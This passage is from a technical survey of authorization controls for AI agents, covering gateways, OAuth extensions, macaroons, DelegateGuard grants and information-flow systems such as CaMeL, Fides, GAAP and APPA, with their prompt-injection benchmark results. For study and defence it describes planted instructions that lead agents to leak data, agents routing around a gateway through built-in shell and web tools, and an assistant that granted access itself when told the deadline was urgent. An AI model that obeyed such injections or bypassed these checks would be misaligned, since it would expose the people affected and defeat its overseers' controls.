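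*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes two systems that apply such rules: Progent and its own gateway, also called aiAuthZ. Progent (Shi et al., 2025) has a language for writing least-privilege rules about tool calls, and it checks every call against them inside the agent's own process. Kodathala objects that an attacker can influence that process through the model, so the aiAuthZ gateway makes the decision on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it can't read or change the rules.

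The gateway also checks who is asking. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, the gateway verifies it, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments follow the policy, and whether the agent has made too many calls. The argument rules can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data in a write.

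Signatures stop Bob from posing as the manager. In a test of nine attack scenarios, the full design blocked all of them, while a reduced version with only argument rules blocked four and missed the five in which someone posed as the agent's owner. Signatures don't help when an overtime record contains an instruction to copy Bob, because the agent is then working on the manager's genuine request. Kodathala acknowledges that only the argument rules and call limits restrict such an injection, so here only the list with Alice's address stops the agent from copying Bob.

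Kodathala tested such a list on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, by allowing payments only to known payees. Across two models, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments to the attacker's account. However, no attack had succeeded without the gateway either, so the test doesn't show that the list prevents successful attacks. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed from 100 to 80 percent. The manager would have the same problem whenever someone new stood in for Alice.

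A larger test used 15 models and eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight scenarios each refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks, and with the gateway no dangerous call reached a tool. This result means less than the smaller test's, though it is more impressive, because Kodathala had assigned the caller a role that didn't permit those tools. Any system that enforced the roles would have blocked the calls.

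A recipient list is also weak because it applies to the tool and not to the data. If the same agent sends Bob the shift plan every month, the list must include both Alice and Bob, so the gateway also allows a call that sends Bob the overtime summary. The company could write a separate list for each task, but the gateway would then need to identify which task a call belongs to and have evidence of what the message contains. The gateway also doesn't check purpose, only the user's role and the arguments of the call.

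### Getting around the rule

A rule on one mail tool doesn't limit an agent that has another way to send data. The agent might run a command that sends mail, upload the summary to a website, or put it in a calendar invitation. Kodathala observed such a bypass in tests with two agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls. When the runtime's built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside the gateway, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

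Kodathala offers three remedies, in order of increasing strength:

- A program scans the runtime's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway.
- The administrator puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.
- The gateway keeps all passwords and tokens, and adds them to a call only after approving it.

The last remedy would leave a second mail tool without a token, but it wouldn't stop an upload to a website that accepts files from anyone. The company would also need to restrict network access.

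The tool can also bypass the rule. The aiAuthZ gateway normally approves or refuses a proposed call but doesn't carry it out, so a package like postmark-mcp could still add its extra address after the call is approved.

It's also unclear how much the separate machine contributes, because Kodathala hasn't compared aiAuthZ with Progent on the same tasks, and any system with the same list of recipients would refuse the same calls. The separate machine matters most if an attacker gains control of the agent's process and can edit rules stored there.

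### Recording both the manager and the agent

If the mail service itself blocked delivery of the summary to Bob, the block would apply whichever tool the agent used. To do this, the service would need more information than an ordinary mail token contains, and two extensions of OAuth can supply some of it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension that lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a token that represents the manager and, optionally, one that represents the agent. The server decides whether to issue a new token and what to put in it.

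The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the manager, so the mail service can't distinguish the agent from the manager. Under delegation, it identifies the manager as the subject and includes the agent as the actor in the "act" field. The mail service could then let the manager write to anyone but let the agent write only to Alice.

But token exchange doesn't create that restriction. Like an ordinary mail token, the new token has no standard field for who may receive a message. A token that names both the manager and the agent also works for a message to Bob, unless the mail service has its own rule about the agent.

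The standard is also of limited use when several agents are involved. If the main agent passes the job to a mail agent, the token can list both of them, one nested inside the other. But Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, so earlier actors are listed only for information. An exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so revoking the manager's original token doesn't necessarily revoke the mail agent's.

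### Naming Alice in an OAuth request

The other extension lets a request include the details that scopes leave out. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants to permit a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The request contains a structured object whose fields can specify the amount, the payee and the payee's bank account.

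Every such object has a type, and the type determines which fields it may contain. The standard offers five common fields for designers to reuse: the locations where the permission applies, the actions, the types of data, an identifier for a specific resource, and the level of privilege. None of these is for a recipient or a purpose. A location is the service that accepts the token, much like the audience in an ordinary token. Someone who designs a type for sending documents would have to add the missing fields, and a request might then look like this:

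```json
[
  {
    "type": "send_document",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "identifier": "overtime-summary-september",
    "recipient": "alice@company.example",
    "purpose": "pay_correction",
    "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

The request would take effect in these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the request to the authorization server.
2. The server shows the manager what the agent is asking for, and the manager agrees.
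3. The server issues a token and makes the approved details available to the mail service.
4. The mail service compares each message with those details before delivering it.

Under the standard, the authorization server must refuse a request if it doesn't recognize the type or finds a field that the type doesn't define. It therefore can't silently drop the recipient and issue a general mail token.

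The last step depends on the mail service. If the service checks only that the token permits sending, it will deliver the summary to Bob even though the token names Alice. The service must also be able to check that a message contains the September summary. Even then, it can't verify the stated purpose.

A badly written request can also permit more than the manager meant. When an object lists several values in the common fields, the permission covers every combination of them. Suppose a designer treated recipients the same way, and the manager wanted the agent to send the overtime summary to Alice and the shift plan to Bob. A single object listing both documents and both recipients would also let the agent send the summary to Bob. The manager would need a separate object for each pair of document and recipient.

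The standard has no general method for deciding whether one request is broader than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the type. Suppose the manager has approved sending the summary to "payroll", and the agent requests a token that names Alice. The server can tell that this request is narrower only if the type's designer has specified that Alice belongs to payroll.

In the Biometric Update opinion article *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who has built AI products for companies, recommends using the two extensions together. His team tested an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. Vuppala points out that neither extension decides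 what a user may delegate, and that the receiving system has to enforce the limits. In his design, a separate service holds the credential for changing access, so the assistant can't grant access however urgent the request seems.

### What current standards require of agents

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, makes authorization optional. A server that supports authorization over the web should follow the specification. A server that exchanges data with its client through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

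A tool server that follows the specification must accept only tokens that name it as the audience, and mustn't pass a client's token to another service. In the overtime example, the mail tool's server therefore needs a separate token for Gmail. Even if the client's token named Alice, Gmail would never receive that token, so the tool's server would have to enforce the limit before contacting Gmail.

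The specification relies on scopes, but it lets a server determine which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments. A mail server could use this to require a special scope for messages to anyone outside payroll, but it doesn't have to.

Permissions also tend to grow under these rules. If a token lacks a scope, the client should request a new token that covers both the missing scope and those it requested earlier. This saves the user from approving the same things repeatedly, but a scope needed for one message remains available for later ones. The Model Context Protocol specification does not list Token Exchange or Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on.

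The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received proposals to fill some of the gaps:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom in different kinds of token.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and validating the list of actors as tokens change hands.
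- Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a way for a client to find out which details a request must contain. At present, clients depend on private agreements with each service.

These are drafts, so they don't yet bind anyone. The proposals by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues would give the mail service better evidence about the agents involved. Zehavi's proposal would make it easier to use a type that names a recipient, but someone would still have to define the type and persuade mail services to enforce it.

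Little published evidence shows what companies use. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people can trace an agent's important actions to a person, confirm that the actions stayed within what that person delegated, and contest them afterward. Some companies may have better controls that they haven't described publicly.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that tokens suit agents that delegate to other agents. A token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, while the agent's circumstances and plans change. Each further delegation also needs another token. They propose treating a delegation as a set of conditions that software evaluates at each action, and they require the limits to narrow at every step.

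### Credentials that can only become narrower

Hardy's answer to the confused deputy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a thing and carries the right to act on it. The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version, which researchers call attenuation. For example, the main agent could have permission to read the overtime records and write to Alice, and give the mail agent only the permission to write to Alice.

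Macaroons, a kind of credential that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, make this possible without a new request to the authorization server. A macaroon carries conditions, which its designers call caveats, and any holder can add more. A chain of digital fingerprints protects the conditions:

s₀ = H(K, id)

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

K is a secret key that only the issuing service has, and id identifies the macaroon. H computes a fingerprint from a key and a text, and cᵢ is the i-th condition. Each fingerprint serves as the key for the next. The holder receives the id, all the conditions and the latest fingerprint, but not the earlier fingerprints.

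Suppose the mail service issues a macaroon to the manager. The manager's software adds the condition "recipient is Alice", computes the new fingerprint and gives the result to the main agent. The main agent adds "before 5 pm today" and passes it to the mail agent. Neither agent can remove the limit to Alice, because doing so requires the fingerprint from before the manager's software added that condition, and nobody can work backward to it from a later one. When the mail agent sends a message, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks every condition.

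Anyone who obtains the original macaroon can use it without the conditions added later, so the manager's software must keep it away from the agents. The mail service must also be able to interpret the condition "recipient is Alice", just as it must interpret the fields of a detailed OAuth request.

### DelegateGuard's grants

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply attenuation to agents that hand work to other agents. Their reference monitor keeps a table of grants, and each agent refers to its grant by an identifier that it can't forge. A grant has seven parts:

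G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- p is the purpose, written as a path such as "pay-correction/send".
- L is the set of labels for the data that the holder may move, such as "overtime".
- O is the set of permitted operations, such as reading, transforming or transmitting.
- S is the set of sinks that the data may reach.
- d is the depth, which limits how many more times the authority can pass from one agent to another.
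- r shows whether someone has revoked the grant.

The prototype has no expiry time, although a company could add one as a further limit.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor compares it with the agent's grant. Let hₐ, pₐ, oₐ and sₐ be the agent, purpose, operation and sink of the proposed action, and Lₐ the labels of the data it moves. The monitor permits the action only if all six conditions hold:

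hₐ = h ∧ pₐ ⪯ p ∧ oₐ ∈ O ∧ Lₐ ⊆ L ∧ sₐ ∈ S ∧ active

The symbol ⪯ means the action's purpose equals the granted purpose or is below it in the path. "Active" means nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it descends from.

An agent can create a grant for another agent, with parts p′, L′, O′, S′ and d′, only if:

p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d

The new grant can therefore keep or narrow each set but not add to it, and its depth is always lower than that of the grant it came from. An agent whose grant has a depth of zero can't delegate.

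Suppose the manager's request produces a grant for the main agent, which creates a narrower one for the mail agent. The mail agent then proposes two messages:

| Part | Main agent's grant | Mail agent's grant | Message to Alice | Message to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Main agent | Mail agent | Mail agent | Mail agent |
| Purpose | pay-correction | pay-correction/send | pay-correction/send | pay-correction/send |
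| Labels | overtime | overtime | overtime | overtime |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transmit | transmit | transmit |
| Sinks | Alice's mailbox, reply to the manager | Alice's mailbox | Alice's mailbox | Bob's mailbox |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Decision | – | – | Permitted | Refused |

The monitor refuses the message to Bob because it fails the condition on sinks, though it meets all the others. The mail agent can't solve this by creating a helper with access to Bob's mailbox, because the mail agent's depth is zero. The main agent can't create one either, because its own grant doesn't include that mailbox.

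Suppose the manager cancels the task while the message to Alice is waiting in a queue. Revoking the main agent's grant also revokes every grant below it, so the monitor blocks the message when the mail agent gets to it. An ordinary recipient list would let the message through because Alice is still an approved recipient.

How well this works depends on how precisely the company defines its sinks. If "email" were a single sink, a grant to email Alice would also permit emailing Bob. The monitor also checks labels and sinks separately, so a single grant that covered overtime records and shift plans, and listed both Alice and Bob, would permit sending the overtime summary to Bob. To prevent this, the manager's request would have to produce two grants, one for each pair of data and recipient.

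The purpose condition is weaker than the sink condition. The monitor checks it by comparing two pieces of text, so an agent could state "pay-correction/send" for any message. In the researchers' tests, attackers gained nothing by stating misleading purposes, because the labels and sinks still restricted them.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing a contract, reviewing code and writing notes about customers. In each workflow, the attacker tried to send data to an outside sink, create a grant with more authority, or act after a grant was revoked. The hostile instruction appeared in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. These combinations produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked cases, and the researchers paired each with a harmless one.

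In scripted tests, the monitor permitted all 45 harmless actions and blocked all 45 attacks. Tran-Truong and colleagues note that any monitor that correctly applied their conditions would do the same, so this result only confirms that the code works. They also ran the monitor on 517,401 real emails from Enron, again without a mistake. This was a test of scale, since the monitor doesn't read message text.

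The researchers then gave the attacked cases to two language models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. The monitor blocked all of these proposals. Both are small models from 2024, so the counts don't indicate how often a current model would obey an attacker's instructions. The blocking doesn't depend on the model, though, because the monitor applies the same conditions to any proposal.

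In a longer test, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages, learn why the monitor had refused an action, and try once more. In one email case, the agent proposed the same forbidden transmission after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again. The test had 90 runs, half of them with an attack. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and the agents completed all 45 harmless runs.

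All nine leaks came from the code review workflow, where the agent handles details of a software vulnerability that the company hasn't announced and posts a review comment in a repository that outsiders can read. The agent has permission to post there, so the monitor lets the comment through without checking whether it reveals the vulnerability. The researchers prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such a leak.

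Each workflow had nine of the attacked runs, so DelegateGuard stopped every leak in four workflows and none in code review. The rate of 0.20 therefore reflects the choice of workflows. If two of the five had used a public sink, the rate could have been 0.40. A company should check which of its approved sinks outsiders can read, rather than expect a leak in one of every five attacked runs.

To compare DelegateGuard with simpler controls, the researchers ran scripted agents through complete workflows:

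| Control | Leak rate in attacked runs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 100% |
| List of permitted sinks | 0.20 | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 0.20 | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0.00 | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 0.20 | 100% |

A plain list of permitted sinks leaked no more often than DelegateGuard. For a single agent that handles one kind of data and writes only to Alice, a recipient list would probably be enough. But the list also allowed ten further actions that DelegateGuard refused. In five, an agent tried to finish a job after it was cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink. Sending Bob the overtime summary when he may receive only shift plans is an example of the second kind.

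The filter stopped every leak but blocked most of the legitimate work, because it couldn't distinguish a proper disclosure of confidential data from an improper one.

### What the monitor takes for granted

DelegateGuard assumes that the initial grant is correct. A trusted component called an adapter creates this grant from the user's task. The prototype uses prepared templates, so the tests don't show whether software could derive the right grant from the manager's own words. In the tests of intent certificates, models doing a similar job often misidentified which records a request covered.

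A small mistake in the grant can undo most of the protection. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the permitted sinks, as an administrator might do for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still blocked the 15 attempts to act after revocation. Other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to transmit, stopped legitimate work but released no data. The researchers recommend that a person or a company rule confirm every new outside sink before it enters a grant.

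The labels must also be correct. In the intended design, the software that connects an agent to a mailbox or database labels the data, and agents can't remove the labels. In the tests with adaptive attackers, however, the monitor used labels that the agent itself declared. An agent that declares no labels always passes the label condition, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

The monitor also works only if labels stay attached when an agent changes the data. The overtime records may carry the right label when the agent reads them, but the summary is new text that the model writes. If the summary lacks the label, the monitor can't identify it as overtime data, and an agent that is allowed to send Bob the shift plan could send him the summary too.

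## Can limits on recipients follow the data?

A rule on the final call can't detect whether a message to Bob draws on the shift plan, which he is allowed to read, or on the overtime records, which he is not. To apply the right limit, the software has to track where the text came from, even after the agent has copied, merged or summarized it.

Data can also leave before the agent writes its final message. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that sensitive information can leak through a database query, an argument to an intermediate tool call, a message to another agent, or a note in memory that appears in someone else's session.

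Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks it wherever the data could leave. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no other mechanism that covers both leaks from combining data and leaks that build up across sessions.

### Labels that list the permitted readers

A label can simply list the people who may receive an item. Suppose the manager asks the agent to compare the shift plan with the overtime records. Alice and Bob may read the shift plan, while Alice and Carol, an auditor, may read the overtime records. The comparison draws on both, so only someone who may read both should receive it:

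{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this calculation in a system called Fides. In general, if S₁ and S₂ are the permitted readers of two items and R is everyone who would receive a message based on both, the software allows the message only if:

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂

A list of readers ties the permitted recipients to each item, which a single DelegateGuard grant doesn't do. If an item's list includes Alice but not Bob, a message containing that item passes when it is sent only to Alice and fails when it is sent to both.

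Combining data can shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it. The software also can't reliably determine which inputs a model used, so if the agent reads both documents and then writes a sentence based only on the shift plan, Bob still can't receive that sentence.

Besides the list of readers, which limits where data may go, many systems add an integrity label. This label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and it limits which actions the data may influence. When data is combined, the result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

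### Planning without reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. For the overtime summary, the program might be:

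```python
records = read_overtime("September")
summary = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarize the hours in: {records}", str)
send_email("alice@company.example", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It reads the records and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
2. It passes the records to the quarantined model and tags the resulting summary in the same way.
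3. Before sending the email, it gives the call, the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but the tags describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carry a right to act.

An instruction planted in a record could distort the summary, but it couldn't add Bob as a recipient, because the program already names Alice. If the program instead asked the quarantined model to find Alice's address in a chat, planted text could make the model return Bob's address. The program would be unchanged, so the policy would have to block Bob's address. It could do so because the address came from an untrusted source or because Bob isn't permitted to read the summary. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action.

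The first reports on CaMeL were encouraging. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with comparable task performance.

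Later tests were less favourable. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent. The comparison isn't exact, because they ran CaMeL with GPT-5 and the other systems with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with which CaMeL had performed much worse. They also cite a result of 0 percent for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require steps that the user's request doesn't mention. They attribute this to CaMeL's design, in which the planner writes the whole program before seeing any results.

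CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so if the policy blocks the last email, all the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT checks the program before running it. For example, it can enforce a rule that direct messages must never go to untrusted recipients. If the program takes the address from the quarantined model, CaMeLoT rejects the program and sends the planner a description of the problem so it can repair the program. CaMeLoT can't check the lists of readers this early because they depend on data the program will read, so CaMeL still checks them during the run.

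### Hiding restricted values from the planner

Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets an agent look at one result before choosing its next step, as many tasks require. In a simple version of the loop, every result enters the conversation, and the conversation's label narrows to the recipients allowed to see all of them. After reading both the shift plan and the overtime records, the agent could write only to Alice for the rest of the task, even about something unrelated.

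Fides avoids some of this narrowing. If a result has a stricter label than the conversation, Fides stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the content. It can also have a quarantined model summarize the content, and the summary becomes a new variable with its own label. Because the restricted text never enters the planner's context, the conversation's label stays the same.

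Before a tool call, Fides can apply two rules:

- A consequential action must be based on trusted data.
- Data may go through a channel only if everyone who reads the channel may receive it.

The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A hijacked agent might send Alice a useless summary, but it couldn't send Bob the overtime figures.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The benchmark covers four simulated environments, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table gives the number of successful attacks, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

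| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, checks off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, even in the basic agent. The researchers reviewed the benchmark's counts by hand and removed cases such as messages that the policy permitted. Hiding values let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on, but still far fewer than without protection. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed about 84 percent of tasks and Fides with checks completed 50 percent. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.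 OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better.

These early results show more about trust than about recipients, because the researchers created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, information a company wouldn't have in advance.

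### Data that comes back from another service

Suppose the agent uploads the overtime records to a payroll website on Monday. On Friday, the manager asks it to download a receipt from that site and forward it to Bob. The receipt may include the overtime figures, but nothing in Friday's task shows where they came from. According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL tracks data only within one program, and Fides only within one task.

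The GAAP system (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) keeps a log of disclosures across tasks, recording the data item, the outside party that received it, the time and the call. When the agent later gets data from the payroll site, GAAP treats that data as possibly containing anything the site has received. It would therefore ask the manager whether Bob may receive the overtime records.

GAAP builds its list of permitted readers by asking the user about each new pair of data item and outside party. It saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure just once. The company that runs the model counts as an outside party, so GAAP can protect data even if an attacker controls the model, provided the user keeps private data out of the prompt and refers to it by name.

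Annotations on each tool make GAAP's questions more precise. For example, an annotation can identify the address in the "To" field as the recipient, so that GAAP asks about Bob rather than everyone the mail server can reach. Another can record that a service never returns a password it has received.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP prevented every leak. All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five did so against an agent with a second model as judge, and five against Conseca, which has an isolated model write the policy for each task. The test didn't include CaMeL.

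GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and about 10 percent worse on AgentDyn. In those two benchmarks the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results show how much GAAP's planning method reduced performance, but not the effect of any refusals.

The other drawbacks were larger. Running both benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task when it saved the answers and 3.8 when it didn't. One early task required 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them.

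### Releasing a single call

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, July 2026) concentrates on what an agent can do after a check fails. It labels the conversation with a set of readers and a level of trust. Because the set of readers only shrinks, the researchers can prove that reading more data will never make a forbidden recipient acceptable.

Before the software makes a call, APPA checks the exact call with all its arguments filled in and works out how it would change the label. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that looked only at the label from before the call would find nothing confidential and allow the email. APPA includes the ledger's declared label in the check and blocks the call before the tool reads anything. It also checks a tool's result before the agent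 sees it, because the result may not match the tool's description.

When APPA refuses a call, it reports what could make the call acceptable:

- The agent can first complete a required step, such as logging a clearance.
- Registered software can remove the restricted details, producing a version with a wider label.
- The agent can read restricted data in a temporary branch, which has its own label and returns only a limited result.
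- An outside authority can approve the call.

The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the company limits in advance what the authority may approve. Each approval covers only one exact call and leaves the label unchanged. If the authority lets the agent send Bob one summary, a second message to him requires a new approval.

One of the researchers' tests closely resembles the merged summary for Alice. The user asks the agent to combine project codes from an HR file and a finance file, then email the result to the chief financial officer and copy the controller. Only the chief financial officer may read both files, so APPA should allow the email to the officer and block the copy to the controller.

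Kravchenko and colleagues ran two benchmarks with three models from 2026. AgentThreatBench contains 24 security tasks, and Bench-Corp, which they designed themselves, contains 20 office scenarios. They compared APPA with two configurations of Fides. Ranges cover the different models and prompts, and for Fides both configurations:

| Benchmark | APPA: tasks completed | APPA: successful attacks | Fides: tasks completed | Fides: attack success |
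|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0 of 720 runs | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0 of 600 runs | 36–46% | 26–35% |

On Bench-Corp, agents without enforcement completed 90 to 92.5 percent of tasks, so APPA's checks reduced completion only slightly there. Completion depended heavily on the ways agents could recover from a refusal. With one model, it fell to 35 percent without the recovery suggestions and to 56.5 percent without the temporary branches, although no attacks succeeded in either case.

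The comparison doesn't show that Fides is a weaker design, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves, and those policies left out several limits that Bench-Corp tests, including the exact recipients. The 1,320 APPA runs repeat 44 tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than runs on 1,320 different tasks would be.

APPA's evaluation omits AgentDojo partly because the benchmark's attacks no longer work on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 runs without a defence in the workspace environment. Testing such a model with these attacks can't distinguish a good defence from no defence, which is another reason to treat AgentDojo results from 2025 as early ones.

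### Posting to a shared channel

Everyone who can read a shared channel is a recipient. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes identity standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel and lets it use her access to company files. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent uses the financial officer's access to read the salary schedules and answers in the channel, where everyone can now read the chief executive's salary.

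Everyone in the channel can read the answer, so the agent has to check their permissions as well as the analyst's. If M is the set of channel members and S is the set of people allowed to read the answer, the agent may post only if M ⊆ S. For the merged overtime summary, S contains only Alice, so the agent couldn't post it even in a channel that Alice shares with Carol.

Kolhe recommends applying the limit before the agent reads anything. The authorization system would identify the data that every member of the channel may see and give the agent a credential for only that data, so the salaries would never reach the agent. Kolhe works on agent products at Okta, an identity company that sells such controls, and reports no tests of the approach. The approach can also make an agent less useful, since adding one junior analyst to the channel reduces what the agent can tell everyone there. A private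 reply to the financial officer would avoid that problem.

A channel's members may change after the check. Suppose only Alice and the manager belong to a channel when the agent posts the overtime summary. If Bob joins the next day and the service shows him old messages, he can read the summary. Checking immediately before posting catches people who joined while the message was waiting, but not those who join later. The company would also have to check each new member against the labels on earlier posts, or hide those posts from new members.

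Even a fixed address can change owners. Kolhe describes a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, whose list of approved destinations included a web domain with an expired registration. The new owner bought the domain for $5 and could receive customer data because the system still trusted it.

### When nobody may receive the result

Labels can spread until nothing useful can leave. If the agent adds a third document that only Carol may read to the comparison of shifts and overtime, the list of readers is empty:

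{Alice} ∩ {Carol} = ∅

One way to reduce this is to track more precisely which inputs influence a model's answer. Costa and colleagues describe research on identifying those inputs and generating the answer again from them alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels.

The usual remedy is declassification, an authorized decision to release data that a rule would otherwise block. In one Bench-Corp scenario, the agent has to email the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy", which is in a confidential HR file. Approved software removes the other personal details so the agent can send the name. APPA's single-call approvals also release data, but they don't change its label.

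Fides can also account for how much information an answer can carry. The planner can require a quarantined model to answer only yes or no, or to choose from a short list. A policy may then treat the answer less strictly than free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main experiments because few AgentDojo tasks required it.

Short answers still carry information. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find an exact number of overtime hours between 0 and 127. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the company decide whether to release anything, even in a restricted format. Zhou and Zhang add that a single "yes" can have large consequences if the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company.

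How often labels block useful work depends on the tasks. Stanley and colleagues found that none of their 20 tasks failed for this reason, while Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to provoke such failures.

### Missing and wrong labels

All these systems depend on correct labels. If someone lists Bob as a reader of the overtime records by mistake, the software will calculate the wrong set of recipients and let the message through. An incorrect tool description can also let data reach the wrong person. GAAP might request permission to send the summary to Alice, based on the "To" field, while a tool like postmark-mcp secretly copies it to someone else. Stanley and colleagues want the public to review annotations, as programmers do with widely used security software. Without an annotation, GAAP treats a service as if it may return everything it has received, which is safer but leads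 to more permission requests.

APPA treats a missing label as unknown. The agent can work with unlabeled data, but when it tries to send the data, approved software must supply a label or the call fails. This lets a company add labels gradually, starting with its most sensitive tools. The approved software can still supply the wrong label, and one that is too permissive will let data reach recipients who should not have it.

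### Influence without copying

Data can also affect what an agent does without appearing in any message. Suppose the agent sends Bob the shift plan only if nobody worked more than 60 hours of overtime. Bob is allowed to read the shift plan, so its label permits the message. But if he knows about the condition, he learns something about the overtime records from whether the plan arrives. Researchers call this an implicit flow.

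Costa and colleagues acknowledge that Fides doesn't prevent implicit flows. It guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, and g is the effect of a particular series of steps. The symbol =ₗ means that an observer who sees only public data can't tell two versions apart. If the overtime figures change but the agent takes the same steps, Bob sees the same result. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the figures lead the agent to take different steps.

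Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy as a compromise that other security software also uses. They considered a stricter guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

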